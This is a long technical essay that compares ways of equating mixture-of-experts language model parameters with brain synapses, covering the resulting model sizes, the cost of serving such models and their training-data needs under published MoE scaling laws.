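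Experiments have given conflicting results on how far extra reasoning compensates for sparsity. Abnar and colleagues gave models worked examples of different lengths to vary how much reasoning they wrote out on GSM8K. As the average target length rose from one word to about 70, a dense model with 14 billion parameters improved from 20% to 70%, while one with 0.5 billion improved only from 1% to 5%. The one MoE model they tested gained more per extra word than they would expect from dense models with a similar number of active parameters. It also stored more parameters than those models, which could explain its advantage.

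Nakamura and colleagues instead had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy, but models with too many experts still did worse at maths than those with fewer. As the number of answers per problem increased, this gap shrank for models that used eight experts per token and grew for those that used two. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct answers to maths problems, also raised accuracy without removing the gap.

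Abnar and colleagues compared an MoE model with dense models of similar active size, while Nakamura and colleagues compared MoE models that stored different numbers of experts. The two studies' methods also use compute differently. A model writing a longer answer can build on its earlier steps, while separate attempts at a problem cannot use each other's results.

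## How large is the model under each way of matching synapses, and what does it cost to run?

Storage and computation suggest different ways of matching a model to the brain, and the resulting models differ enormously in size. Five rules cover the main possibilities:

- The total match sets total parameters equal to the number of synapses.
- The active match sets active parameters equal to the number of synapses.
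- The dense-equivalent match does the same with the model's dense-equivalent size, which is the size of the dense model that reaches the same training loss.
- The per-step match sets total parameters equal to all synapses, and active parameters equal to the synapses in use during one time step.
- The compute match starts from the brain's FLOP per second and works out the parameters from that.

The table applies each way of matching synapses to a brain with 1e14 synapses. Each model uses 1/32 of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 does, except under the per-step match, where the brain's firing rate determines the fraction.

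| Rule | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per pass | Passes per second | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total match | 1e14 | 3.1e12 | 6.3e12 | 1 | 6.3e12 |
| Per-step match (100 ms, 1 Hz) | 1e14 | 9.5e12 | 1.9e13 | 10 | 1.9e14 |
| Dense-equivalent match | 5.7e14 | 1.8e13 | 3.5e13 | 1 | 3.5e13 |
| Active match | 3.2e15 | 1e14 | 2e14 | 1 | 2e14 |
| Compute match | 1.1e16 | 3.3e14 | 6.7e14 | 15 | 1e16 |

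The smallest model stores 36 times as many parameters as Kimi K3, and the largest about 3,800 times as many. The matching rules differ by a factor of 1,600 in FLOP per second. The FLOP-per-second figures for the total, dense-equivalent and active matches assume one pass per second, and would be four times higher at a human reading speed of four tokens per second.

For a dense model, the total, active and dense-equivalent matches give the same parameter count. If a model stores r times as many parameters as it uses, switching from the total match to the active match multiplies both its total and active parameter counts by r. Switching to the dense-equivalent match instead multiplies them by about the square root of r. The choice would matter little for Mixtral, where r is 3.6, but a great deal for K2, where r is much higher.

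If the brain has 1e15 synapses, every row except the last grows tenfold. That is a bigger change than switching from the total match to the dense-equivalent match, but smaller than switching to the active match. The compute match doesn't change, because it starts from Cotra's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, which fits both 1e14 synapses at 10 FLOP per spike and 1e15 synapses at 1 FLOP per spike.

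### The case for each rule

For factual knowledge, the total match has the best evidence. In Li's tests of obscure facts, MoE models scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than dense models with the same total parameters, so an MoE model recalls facts roughly as well as a dense model of its full size. But the total match ignores computation. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, 1e14 spikes reach the brain's synapses every second, while this model uses 3.1e12 parameters per pass. It would need 32 passes per second to use its connections as often as the brain does.

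Some comparisons equate synapses with parameters without specifying total or active parameters. The blogger Beren multiplied the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each to get 16 trillion parameters, and put the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion. The same method gives 400 to 700 billion for the brain's language areas. Beren noted that this was close to PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, and inferred that language models were already near human level at language. For Kimi K3, the result depends on which count is used, since its 2.8 trillion total parameters are well above Beren's range for language and its 104 billion active parameters are well below it.

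The active match gives a model as much computation per pass as a dense network with one parameter per synapse. A forecaster can therefore reuse an older forecast's estimate of the compute needed to run a dense model, and treat the idle experts as extra capacity. Karnofsky took a related view when he excluded MoE models from his comparison with the mouse brain. But the active match sets active parameters equal to all synapses, even though most synapses are idle in any one step. It also gives the model 32 times as many stored parameters as the brain has synapses, which is hard to justify if stored parameters hold knowledge.

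The per-step match reproduces both how many connections the brain has and how often it uses them. The brain has no standard time step, however, and the number of active parameters depends on the step chosen. The model would have 2e12 active parameters with steps of 20 milliseconds and 2.2e13 with steps of 250 milliseconds. Its FLOP per second would hardly change, from 2e14 with the shorter steps to 1.8e14 with the longer ones, because shorter steps mean more passes per second. The firing rate matters much more, since at Lennie's 0.16 Hz the model would need only about 3e13 FLOP per second.

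At 1 Hz, the per-step match and the active match require almost the same FLOP per second. Both use connections about 1e14 times each second, but the active match stores 32 times as many parameters.

Cotra's neural network anchors use the compute match, which compares computation directly and so doesn't depend on whether a parameter resembles a synapse. Its weak point is the conversion to parameters, which depends on the assumed number of passes per second. The figures in the table include her tenfold allowance for inferior design and assume 15 passes per second, the rate implied by her median ratio of compute to parameters. At one pass per second, 1e16 FLOP/s would instead correspond to 5e15 active parameters and 1.6e17 in total.

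The estimate of the brain's compute is also uncertain. Some researchers think each synapse does the equivalent of about 1,000 FLOP/s, mostly because of learning processes. With 1e14 synapses, that comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, a hundred times Cotra's central figure. Matching compute determines only the number of active parameters, so a forecaster has to assume what fraction of parameters is active to get the total.

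### Dense-equivalent size

The dense-equivalent match avoids choosing between the two counts by asking how well the model performs. As a match for synapses, it extends a measure that researchers devised for comparing language models with each other. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, introduced the measure as the "effective parameter count". They trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts per layer, and fitted this formula for the loss L:

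log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at a few hundred. A model's dense-equivalent size is the N that gives the same predicted loss when the number of experts is set to one. With the coefficients for the best of the three routing methods, a model with 370 million active parameters and 64 experts is equivalent to a dense model with about 1.4 billion parameters, or 3.7 times its active count.

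In this formula, the benefit of adding experts depends on b + c log N, where N is the number of active parameters, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. The benefit shrinks as N grows and reaches zero at about 1e12 active parameters, or 937 billion with the unrounded coefficients. Every model in the table above has more active parameters than that, so according to the formula their experts would add nothing.

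Clark and colleagues warned against reading the limit that way. They trained all their models on 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. They expected the limit to rise with more training data.

Later work gave training data a larger role. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses more than 280 experiments to fit a formula that predicts loss from active parameters, the number of experts and the amount of training data. According to this formula, an MoE model can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than a dense one. The many scaling laws published since 2022 disagree, and *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds a consensus only that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

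Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found that MoE models save more compute relative to dense models as the compute budget grows. They trained over 300 models, each on more than three times the compute-optimal amount of data. At every compute budget, the sparsest models, which used 0.8% of their experts, had the lowest loss.

Ling-mini-beta, built to test the formula, uses 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. Its dense-equivalent size is therefore at least seven times its number of active parameters.

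### The square-root rule

Practitioners often skip these formulas and use a shortcut:

dense-equivalent size ≈ √(N_act × N_tot)

This is the geometric mean of the two counts. The rule goes back at least to a 2024 talk by Albert Jiang of Mistral AI, the company that made Mixtral. According to the summary in Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), he called it a good rule of thumb but said a model's ability also depends on the quality of its training. By 2025 the rule was in everyday use. For example, the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson has a calculator on his website that applies it.

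*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a slightly different version to decide how much data to train on. This version counts parameters outside the experts in full and multiplies those in the experts by √(k/E), where k of E experts are active. For Kimi K2, it gives about 158 billion, compared with 184 billion from the ordinary rule. The paper justifies the formula by intuition, and neither Jiang's rule nor Thompson's calculator comes with a derivation.

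A value between the active and total counts is at least reasonable. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a small MoE model that predicted text better than a dense model with the same active compute, but worse than a dense model with the same total parameter count (85 million).

The rule can also be checked against measured cases. Clark and colleagues added experts to every other feed-forward block. If feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of a dense model's parameters, as in a standard transformer, their 64-expert model has about 8 billion parameters in total. Tian and colleagues also cite DeepSeekMoE, which performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. The last row of the table is calculated for a model of a size that Sarkar and colleagues tested, using the formula they fitted to 150 training runs. This extrapolates slightly beyond their data, because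 none of their runs used a fully dense model.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Dense-equivalent size | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 64 experts | 0.37 billion | about 8 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.8 billion | 16 billion | 7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.855 billion | 17.5 billion | at least 6.1 billion | 3.9 billion |
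| Sarkar and colleagues' formula | 0.625 billion | 20 billion | 5.3 billion | 3.5 billion |

The rule is roughly right in all four cases, but its results for Ling-mini-beta and for Sarkar and colleagues' formula are about a third too low. The match is closer in one analysis of the experiments by Abnar and colleagues, where storing eight times as many parameters as a model uses cuts compute by a factor of three, and storing thirty times as many cuts it by a factor of six. The rule gives the square roots of eight and thirty, which are 2.8 and 5.5.

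Early MoE models often fell short of the square-root rule. *The qs Inequality* (2026) estimates how large a dense model would need to be to match each of several MoE models, as a multiple of the MoE model's active parameters. For Switch-C, which uses one of 2,048 experts, the multiple is only about three. The square-root rule would give three only if Switch-C used a ninth of its parameters on each token, which is implausible with so many idle experts.

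These estimates are sensitive to small differences in loss. In one comparison, adding experts to a model with 1.3 billion active parameters lowered its loss from 2.34 to 2.12. *The qs Inequality* converts this to a difference in size by raising the ratio of the losses to the power 1/0.076, which gives a factor of 3.7. Because that exponent is about 13, a 1% error in the ratio changes the estimated size by about 14%.

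Ling-mini-beta's result corresponds to raising the ratio of total to active parameters to a power of about 0.65, instead of the 0.5 in the square-root rule. If the same is true at brain scale, the dense-equivalent match needs a smaller model. At a ratio of 32, it would need 1.0e13 active parameters and 3.4e14 in total, about 40% fewer of each than in the table.

Extrapolating Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives the opposite trend. For a model with 1e14 total parameters and 3.1e12 active ones, it gives a dense-equivalent size of only about 6e12 parameters, compared with 1.8e13 under the square-root rule. The estimate is low because one of the formula's penalties for sparsity stays the same as models grow, while the gains from size shrink. This extrapolation is very uncertain, since the model is more than a thousand times larger than any they trained. But Tian and colleagues' finding that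 the advantage grows with compute also comes from small models, so it's unclear which trend would hold at this scale.

The answer also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Li, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?*, gave MoE and dense models the same total parameters and training compute. At 2 billion parameters, MoE models that used about 15% to 48% of their parameters did better than the dense model, and the best used about 20%. By this measure, an MoE model's dense-equivalent size can exceed its total parameter count, whereas the square-root rule would put the best model's at about 45% of the total.

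The MoE models could train on more data. Each token took roughly a fifth as much compute, so the best model could train on about five times as many tokens for the same budget. Li and colleagues found that reusing data could largely make up for having less new text, since repeating a smaller dataset reduced the performance of their 7-billion-parameter models only slightly.

An MoE model's dense-equivalent size also depends on which ability is measured. If Li's results on obscure facts hold, its dense-equivalent size for recall is roughly its total parameter count, well above what the square-root rule gives. A forecaster who uses the dense-equivalent match is therefore assuming that training loss, which reflects a particular mixture of knowledge and reasoning, is the right measure for the comparison.

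### What a pass reads from memory

FLOP per token leaves out a large part of the running cost. The chips have to hold every expert in memory, because the next token might use any of them. They also have to read the relevant parameters from memory on every pass, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

The amount they read depends on how many users they serve at once. Developers group users' requests into a batch, and each pass produces one token for every user in it. A single token needs only a few experts in each layer, but different tokens need different ones. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the average number of experts per layer that a batch of b tokens needs:

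experts read = E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^b)

The formula assumes that the router picks k of E experts at random for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight. Its totals of 671 billion stored and 37 billion active parameters imply that about 654 billion are in routed experts and 17 billion are in parts that every token uses. At one byte per parameter, a pass reads the following amounts:

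| Tokens in the batch | Share of routed experts read | Memory read per pass | Memory read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB |
| 10 | 27% | 195 GB | 19 GB |
| 100 | 96% | 644 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 671 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 5,400 | nearly 100% | 671 GB | 0.1 GB |

Processing a batch of 100 already requires reading almost the whole model. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic but read only 37 GB, a seventeenth as much. Larger batches spread the reading over more users until the amount per user is negligible.

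Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, showed how to find that point in *Reiner Pope*, a 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. His example was a DeepSeek-type model on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Reading the model takes a time proportional to its total parameters. The arithmetic takes a time proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the batch size. On most recent GPUs, the two times are equal when

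batch size ≈ 300 × N_tot / N_act

A dense model reaches this point at about 300 users. Pope assumed that DeepSeek's model uses 32 of its 256 experts, which gives 2,400 users. But DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to eight experts and stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses, so the figure should be about 5,400. Pope said that operators usually serve two or three times as many users as the calculation gives, because real systems are less efficient than it assumes.

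The rack starts a new pass about every 20 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to read its entire memory once. That memory holds the model, which all users share, and a record of each user's text so far, called the KV cache, which they can't share. With 2,000 users in a batch, Pope estimated that the rack would produce about 128,000 tokens per second, or around a thousandth of the worldwide traffic that Google had reported for its Gemini models.

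With enough users, the cost per token depends mainly on active parameters, but total parameters matter more when a service has few users or must respond very quickly. Epoch AI analysed the case of fast responses for GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters, of which 275 billion are active. Fast responses require small batches, so arithmetic no longer accounts for most of the cost. Allowing for memory reads, the number of layers and communication between chips, it estimated that GPT-4 costs about as much to serve as a dense model with 950 billion parameters.

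This is the dense equivalent for cost, which may differ from the dense equivalent for performance. By the square-root rule, GPT-4 would perform like a dense model with about 700 billion parameters. If both estimates are right, an equally capable dense model would be cheaper to run at high speed, even though it would require two and a half times as much arithmetic per token.

### Memory for a brain-sized model

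At one byte per parameter, a model's memory in bytes equals its total parameter count. The table shows how many racks each match would need if a rack holds 20 terabytes, the top of the range Patel gave for current Blackwell systems. It also gives the rental cost at $2 per GPU per hour, a price Pope used as an illustration.

| Rule | Memory for parameters | Racks | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
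| Total match | 100 TB | 5 | $720 |
| Per-step match | 100 TB | 5 | $720 |
| Dense-equivalent match | 570 TB | 29 | $4,200 |
| Active match | 3,200 TB | 160 | $23,000 |
| Compute match | 10,700 TB | about 530 | $77,000 |

These are minimum costs because they don't include memory for the KV cache. Storing each parameter in half a byte, as many chips now allow, would halve the costs. Assuming 1e15 synapses would multiply the costs in every row except the last by ten.

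The rental is the same whether the racks serve one user or thousands. With its ratio of 32, the total match needs a batch of about 9,600 users. A pass every 20 milliseconds would then produce 480,000 tokens per second, at about $0.42 per million tokens. With a single user, the racks would read only the active parameters, which takes at least 3 milliseconds per pass, so they could produce at most 320 tokens per second, at more than $600 per million. A forecast that multiplies FLOP per token by the price of a FLOP assumes a large batch, so it would badly underestimate the cost of running one copy of the model alone.

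Under the active match, a full batch costs 32 times as much per token, or about $13 per million tokens. Filling the batch still takes 9,600 users, because that number depends on the ratio of the two parameter counts, not on the model's size.

Size does affect speed. When a model is too big for one rack, the operator can put successive layers on different racks, and each token passes through them in order. This solves the memory problem but doesn't make a pass faster. With full batches, each rack takes about 20 milliseconds to read its share, so a pass takes about 0.1 seconds for the total match or the per-step match, which use five racks each. That is just fast enough for the per-step match's ten passes per second. A pass would take nearly 0.6 seconds for the dense-equivalent match.

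For the two largest models, a single layer would not fit on a rack. With 100 layers, slightly more than Kimi K3 has, each layer would take 32 terabytes under the active match and 107 under the compute match. Splitting a layer across racks means sending tokens between them partway through the layer, over links that Pope said are about eight times slower than those inside a rack. Even if those links caused no delay, a full pass on the minimum number of racks would take more than 1.5 seconds, while the compute match assumes 15 passes per second.

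Bigger racks would ease this constraint. Pope told Dwarkesh that Nvidia's next design connects roughly four times as many GPUs. With the same memory per GPU, a rack would have about 80 terabytes, enough to hold a layer of the active match but not a layer of the compute match.

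## How much training data does each match imply?

Forecasters estimate how much training data a model needs from its size, using scaling laws fitted to dense models. For an MoE model, the best evidence favours using a parameter count between active and total, close to the model's dense-equivalent size. On that basis, a model with 1e14 total parameters and Kimi K2's active fraction would need about 7e14 tokens, but no one has run large enough experiments to confirm this.

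### From the power 0.8 to proportional growth

For a model with P parameters, Cotra's formula gives 1,700 × P^0.8 training examples. For a language model, the natural example is a single token. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to find the compute-optimal combination of size and data, meaning the one with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. They found that data should grow in proportion to size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

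Jacob Hilton worked out the effect on Cotra's anchors in a comment under a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Suppose a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones. With an exponent of 0.8, it needs 10,000 times as much data, but if data grows in proportion to model size, it needs 100,000 times as much. Proportional growth therefore means that training takes ten times as much compute as Cotra estimated.

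Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replied that the finding should make transformative AI arrive sooner, since it showed how to reach any given performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed, but pointed out that Cotra's anchor fixes the parameter count from the brain's compute, so the finding raises the compute needed to train a model of that size, though the extra data also makes the model better. The correction matters less than it first seems, because Cotra's full model spreads its probability over many exponents and gives substantial weight to data growing in proportion to parameters or faster.

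The two laws agree at about 4 billion parameters and then diverge. For a dense model with 1e14 parameters, Cotra's central values give 2.7e14 tokens, while 20 tokens per parameter gives 2e15. The choice between total and active parameters also matters more under the proportional law, because its exponent is higher. K2 has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, so using the total multiplies the data by 32 under the proportional law and by 16 under Cotra's.

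### Sparse models at a fixed budget

Abnar and colleagues measured how the best combination of model size and data changes with sparsity. They trained models with seven levels of sparsity at five compute budgets, from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP, on parts of a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For each budget, they fitted a curved surface that predicts loss from total parameters and sparsity, and looked for its lowest points.

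At a fixed compute budget, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens. At every budget, as sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose, the best active count fell and the loss fell. In the largest runs, the best active count was about 2.9 billion for a dense model and 1.3 billion for a model with 95% of its experts idle. The dense model therefore trained on about 57 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had found. The sparse model trained on about 128 billion, or 99 per active parameter.

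These results assume that a developer can use as many total parameters as is best for the training budget. Abnar and colleagues found that when the total is fixed, the best level of sparsity rises with the model's size and falls as the training budget grows. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* shows the same pattern for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The best number of experts is at least 32 at 1e21 FLOP, eight at 1e23 and one (a dense model) at 1e24. The total match fixes total parameters at 1e14, so a developer with a large enough budget might prefer to use more than 1/32 of them per token.

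### A loss formula with sparsity

Abnar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss. With rounded coefficients, and with A for the share of experts in use, it reads

loss = 0.94 + 16,600 / N_tot^0.60 + 5,460 / D^0.40 + 0.46 × A^0.17 + 17.3 / (A × N_tot)^0.16

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second comes from limited total size and shrinks quickly, to 0.02 at 10 billion parameters. The third comes from limited data and doesn't depend on sparsity. The fourth falls as the model becomes sparser. In the last term, A × N_tot is a rough count of active parameters, so this term is large when a model does little computation per token.

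The formula explains 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68% in the models held out for testing, which had 98% of their experts idle. Above about 6 billion total parameters, it also implausibly predicts that a dense model would reach a lower loss with less compute if it used fewer of its experts, with total parameters and data unchanged. Abnar and colleagues consider the direction of the fourth term reasonable because sparser models did better in their experiments. But they fitted the formula to compute-optimal runs, in which sparser models also trained on more tokens, so the term may include some of the benefit of the extra data. When Sarkar and colleagues adapted the formula, the corresponding term raised the loss as models became sparser. The measured optima are therefore better evidence than the formula, especially for large models.

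### The same loss from the same data

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, used these measurements in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) to estimate how much data MoE models need. By his estimate, a compute-optimal model that uses one in eight of its experts needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many.

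His main conclusion was that a sparse model needs less compute than a dense model to reach a given loss, but the same amount of data. At the same compute, the one-in-32 model has 2.5 times fewer active parameters than the dense model and trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. It also reaches a lower loss, and a dense model would need about six times as much compute to match it. The MoE model can therefore match the dense model's original loss with about a sixth of the compute. Cutting compute that much reduces both active parameters and tokens by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.5, which cancels the increase in tokens.

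| Relative to a dense model | Compute | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-32 MoE, same compute | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| One-in-32 MoE, same loss | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Nesov's example was Llama 3 405B, a dense model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens with about 4e25 FLOP. He estimated that an MoE model with 70 billion active and 2 trillion total parameters would reach the same loss with 6e24 FLOP, but would still need 15 trillion tokens. That is about 220 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 40 per parameter for the dense model. The square-root rule gives this MoE model a dense-equivalent size of about 370 billion parameters, close to Llama's 405 billion.

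The tokens should cancel if sparsity makes each active parameter worth a constant number m of dense ones and leaves the data term of the loss unchanged. An MoE model with N_act active parameters then has the same loss as a dense model with m × N_act parameters for any given amount of training data, and takes 1/m as much compute per token. This constant factor doesn't change which combination of size and data reaches a given loss with the least compute, so the MoE model needs as much data as its dense equivalent. If these assumptions hold, the P in a dense model's data law should be the dense-equivalent size.

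The test by Tian and colleagues is consistent with this, since Ling-mini-beta and its dense equivalent trained on the same trillion tokens. That was about 160 tokens per parameter for the dense model and about 1,170 per active parameter for the MoE model, both far more than compute-optimal. So the comparison supports the claim that the two need the same amount of data, but it can't confirm the figure of 220.

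### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Another LessWrong user accepted Nesov's calculation but doubted that MoE models are therefore unhelpful when data is scarce. A developer with 15 trillion tokens could use the same compute as Llama to train a model with 400 billion active and 8 trillion total parameters. That model might do much better than Llama on the same text.

The two claims are compatible, because Nesov held the loss constant, while the data was held constant in the reply. By the square-root rule, the larger model would be equivalent to a dense model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, its compute-optimal dataset would be about 72 trillion tokens, so 15 trillion would leave it undertrained. It could still have a lower loss than Llama, since extra parameters help even when data is limited.

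Nesov answered that a shortage of data limits how sparse a model should be. Sparser models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens, but once the text runs out, the extra tokens have to be repeats, which help less. In his example, a developer has 1e20 FLOP and only 2 billion tokens of text. The compute-optimal models in Abnar's experiments would go through that text 12 to 31 times, with the sparsest repeating it most. Nesov suggested that the best model might then leave 90–95% of its experts idle, and that 98% might be worse.

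The other user doubted this step and did not see how the plots supported it. Abnar's runs never had to repeat data, so they can't settle the question. Nesov conceded the broader point that a model with 90% of its experts inactive would still do better than a dense one on limited data.

### Theory and later fits

Nesov's conclusion depends on how sparsity enters the terms for size and data. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, approached this through theory and derived an upper bound on a model's error. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

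error ≤ N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act / n + L × T × k × ln(e × E/k) / n

Here n is the number of training samples, L the number of layers and T the length of a text, and the model uses k of E experts in each layer. d measures how many independent ways the data can vary, and β measures the smoothness of the function the model has to learn. The first term falls as the active part of the model grows. The second term is the error from having too little data to fit those active parameters. The third term accounts for the many ways a router could assign tokens to experts.

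The total number of parameters affects this bound only through E, which appears inside a logarithm, so doubling K2's experts from 384 to 768 would raise the routing term by just 14%. When the routing term is small, the compute-optimal amount of data grows as N_act^(1 + 2β/d). Zoubeirou a Mayaki estimated d at about 45 for web text, which gives an exponent of 1.04 if β is 1. This is close to the proportional growth that Hoffmann's team found, but with active parameters in place of a dense model's single parameter count.

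The bound describes the worst case and leaves out any benefit from experts that specialise. If it were exact, a forecaster could put active parameters into the dense law. In the paper's experiments, adding experts raised the loss until the model had eight times as many experts as it used, and adding more lowered it. With four experts in use, the loss fell from 2.73 with 16 experts to 2.37 with 64. The models in the paper's scaling experiments had at most 25 million active parameters, so they are weak evidence of the size of this benefit in large models.

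Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, gave total and active parameters separate terms. They ran 446 experiments on models with up to 3.4 billion total parameters, and checked the formula on models with up to 9 billion. If the number of active experts and the proportion of shared ones are at their best values, it becomes

loss = 1.82 + 39.7 / N_tot^0.238 + 31.1 / N_act^0.238 + 27,100 / D^0.469 + 0.07 × N_act / N_tot

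Total and active parameters have similar weights. The last term penalises models that have a few very wide experts, so it may not apply to a truly dense model. Without that term, a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters performs like a dense one with about five times its active count, compared with 5.7 times under the square-root rule. The active term stays the same however large the total becomes, so in this formula even an unlimited number of experts would be worth at most about a thirtyfold increase in active parameters.

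The data terms in Zhao and colleagues' formula and Abnar's do not depend on sparsity, which supports Nesov's conclusion that models with the same loss need the same data. In the formula from *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, by contrast, the part of the loss that comes from limited data falls faster as data increases when a model has more experts. The exponent on data is about 0.20 for a dense model and 0.27 for one with 32 experts. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found that the exponent for 32 experts was nearly twice the value predicted by the theory.

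Despite this disagreement, all three studies that measured compute-optimal training directly found that MoE models should have fewer active parameters than dense models and train on more tokens. They differ on how this gap changes with the compute budget. The table gives tokens per active parameter, relative to a dense model with the same budget.

| Training budget | *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, 32 experts | Tian and colleagues, 7.8% of experts active |
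|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1e22 FLOP | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Nesov's ratio of 220 to 40, or 5.5, is within the range of the first column but above every value in the second, which covers less sparse models. As budgets grow, the gap closes in one study and widens in the other. Both studies fitted their laws mostly to smaller runs and extrapolated the figures for 1e22 FLOP.

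### Tokens for each match

Multiplying Nesov's ratios by the model sizes gives a first estimate for each match. The table uses 40 tokens per parameter for the dense model and 220 per active parameter for models that use 1/32 of their parameters. For the per-step match, which uses about a tenth of its parameters at a time, the table uses 120, the figure *Slowdown After 2028* gives for a model that uses an eighth of its experts. The last column compares the result with 40 trillion tokens, the size of one of the largest training sets developers had disclosed by early 2025.

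| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens | Multiple of 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1e14 parameters | 1e14 | 40 | 4e15 | 100 |
| Total match | 3.1e12 | 220 | 7e14 | 17 |
| Per-step match | 9.5e12 | 120 | 1.1e15 | 29 |
| Dense-equivalent match | 1.8e13 | 220 | 4e15 | 100 |
| Active match | 1e14 | 220 | 2e16 | 550 |
| Compute match | 3.3e14 | 220 | 7e16 | 1,800 |

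The dense-equivalent match needs as many tokens as the dense model, as Nesov's argument implies. The active match needs more than five times as many, even though it does the same computation per token. The total match needs the fewest. At 40 tokens per parameter, the dense law gives 1.3e14 tokens with active parameters and 4e15 with total parameters, and the estimate for the total match falls between them. With 1e15 synapses, the total match would need 7e15 tokens.

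These estimates assume that the ratios stay constant at sizes far beyond those tested. The sparse models in Abnar's largest runs had about 1.3 billion active parameters. The total match has 2,400 times as many, and the active match has 77,000 times as many. The published formulas don't support constant ratios. The next table extends each formula to brain scale, using 6 FLOP per active parameter per token for Tian and colleagues' law. The first column tests the formulas on a dense model of Llama's size.

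| Data law | Dense, 405 billion | Dense, 1e14 | Total match | Active match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratios | 16 trillion | 4e15 | 7e14 | 2e16 |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.4 trillion | 5e14 | 2e14 | 4e15 |
| *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* | 1.5 trillion | 2e14 | 4e12 | 3e13 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.1 trillion | 2e13 | 7e12 | 4e13 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 0.9 trillion | 9e12 | 2e12 | 9e12 |

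For the total match, the estimates differ by a factor of about 300. Under the lowest, a model with 1e14 parameters would train on less text than many models of 2025. In the last two formulas, the loss from limited data falls much faster than the loss from limited size, so data needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. The same is roughly true of the MoE models in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*. Small errors in these exponents hardly matter at the scale of the experiments but have very large effects when extrapolated over four or five orders of magnitude.

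Llama 3 is some reason to trust the constant ratios more. Its developers found that about 40 tokens per parameter was optimal at 4e25 FLOP, so they trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The four formulas give between a third and a sixteenth of that. Differences in datasets and tokenization may explain some of the gap, but all four formulas are too low. No one has published a comparable measurement for sparse models, so the figure of 220 has less support than 40.

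The number of tokens per parameter could also rise with scale. The ratio was 20 for Chinchilla at 6e23 FLOP and 40 for Llama at 4e25. Nesov acknowledged that some studies find a falling ratio, but he expected it to rise in practice because larger datasets contain worse text and developers will have to repeat data. For a training run of 5e28 FLOP, he estimated that the best design would have 3.5 trillion active and 110 trillion total parameters, which happens to be almost the same size as the total match. He gave it about 700 tokens per active parameter, or 2.5e15 tokens in all, which is 3.6 times the estimate in the table.

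Developers may also train for longer than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Kimi K2 trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the total match would need 1.5e15 tokens. A model of that size is closer to feasible than the dataset it would need. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov puts the largest models possible in 2026 at very roughly 20 trillion total parameters, a fifth of the total match.

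### How much text there is

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text before 2023, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. The total match would need about three times that amount, the dense model 17 times and the active match about 90 times. Developers discard much of the archive's text. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two 2025 models with disclosed training data, were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens.

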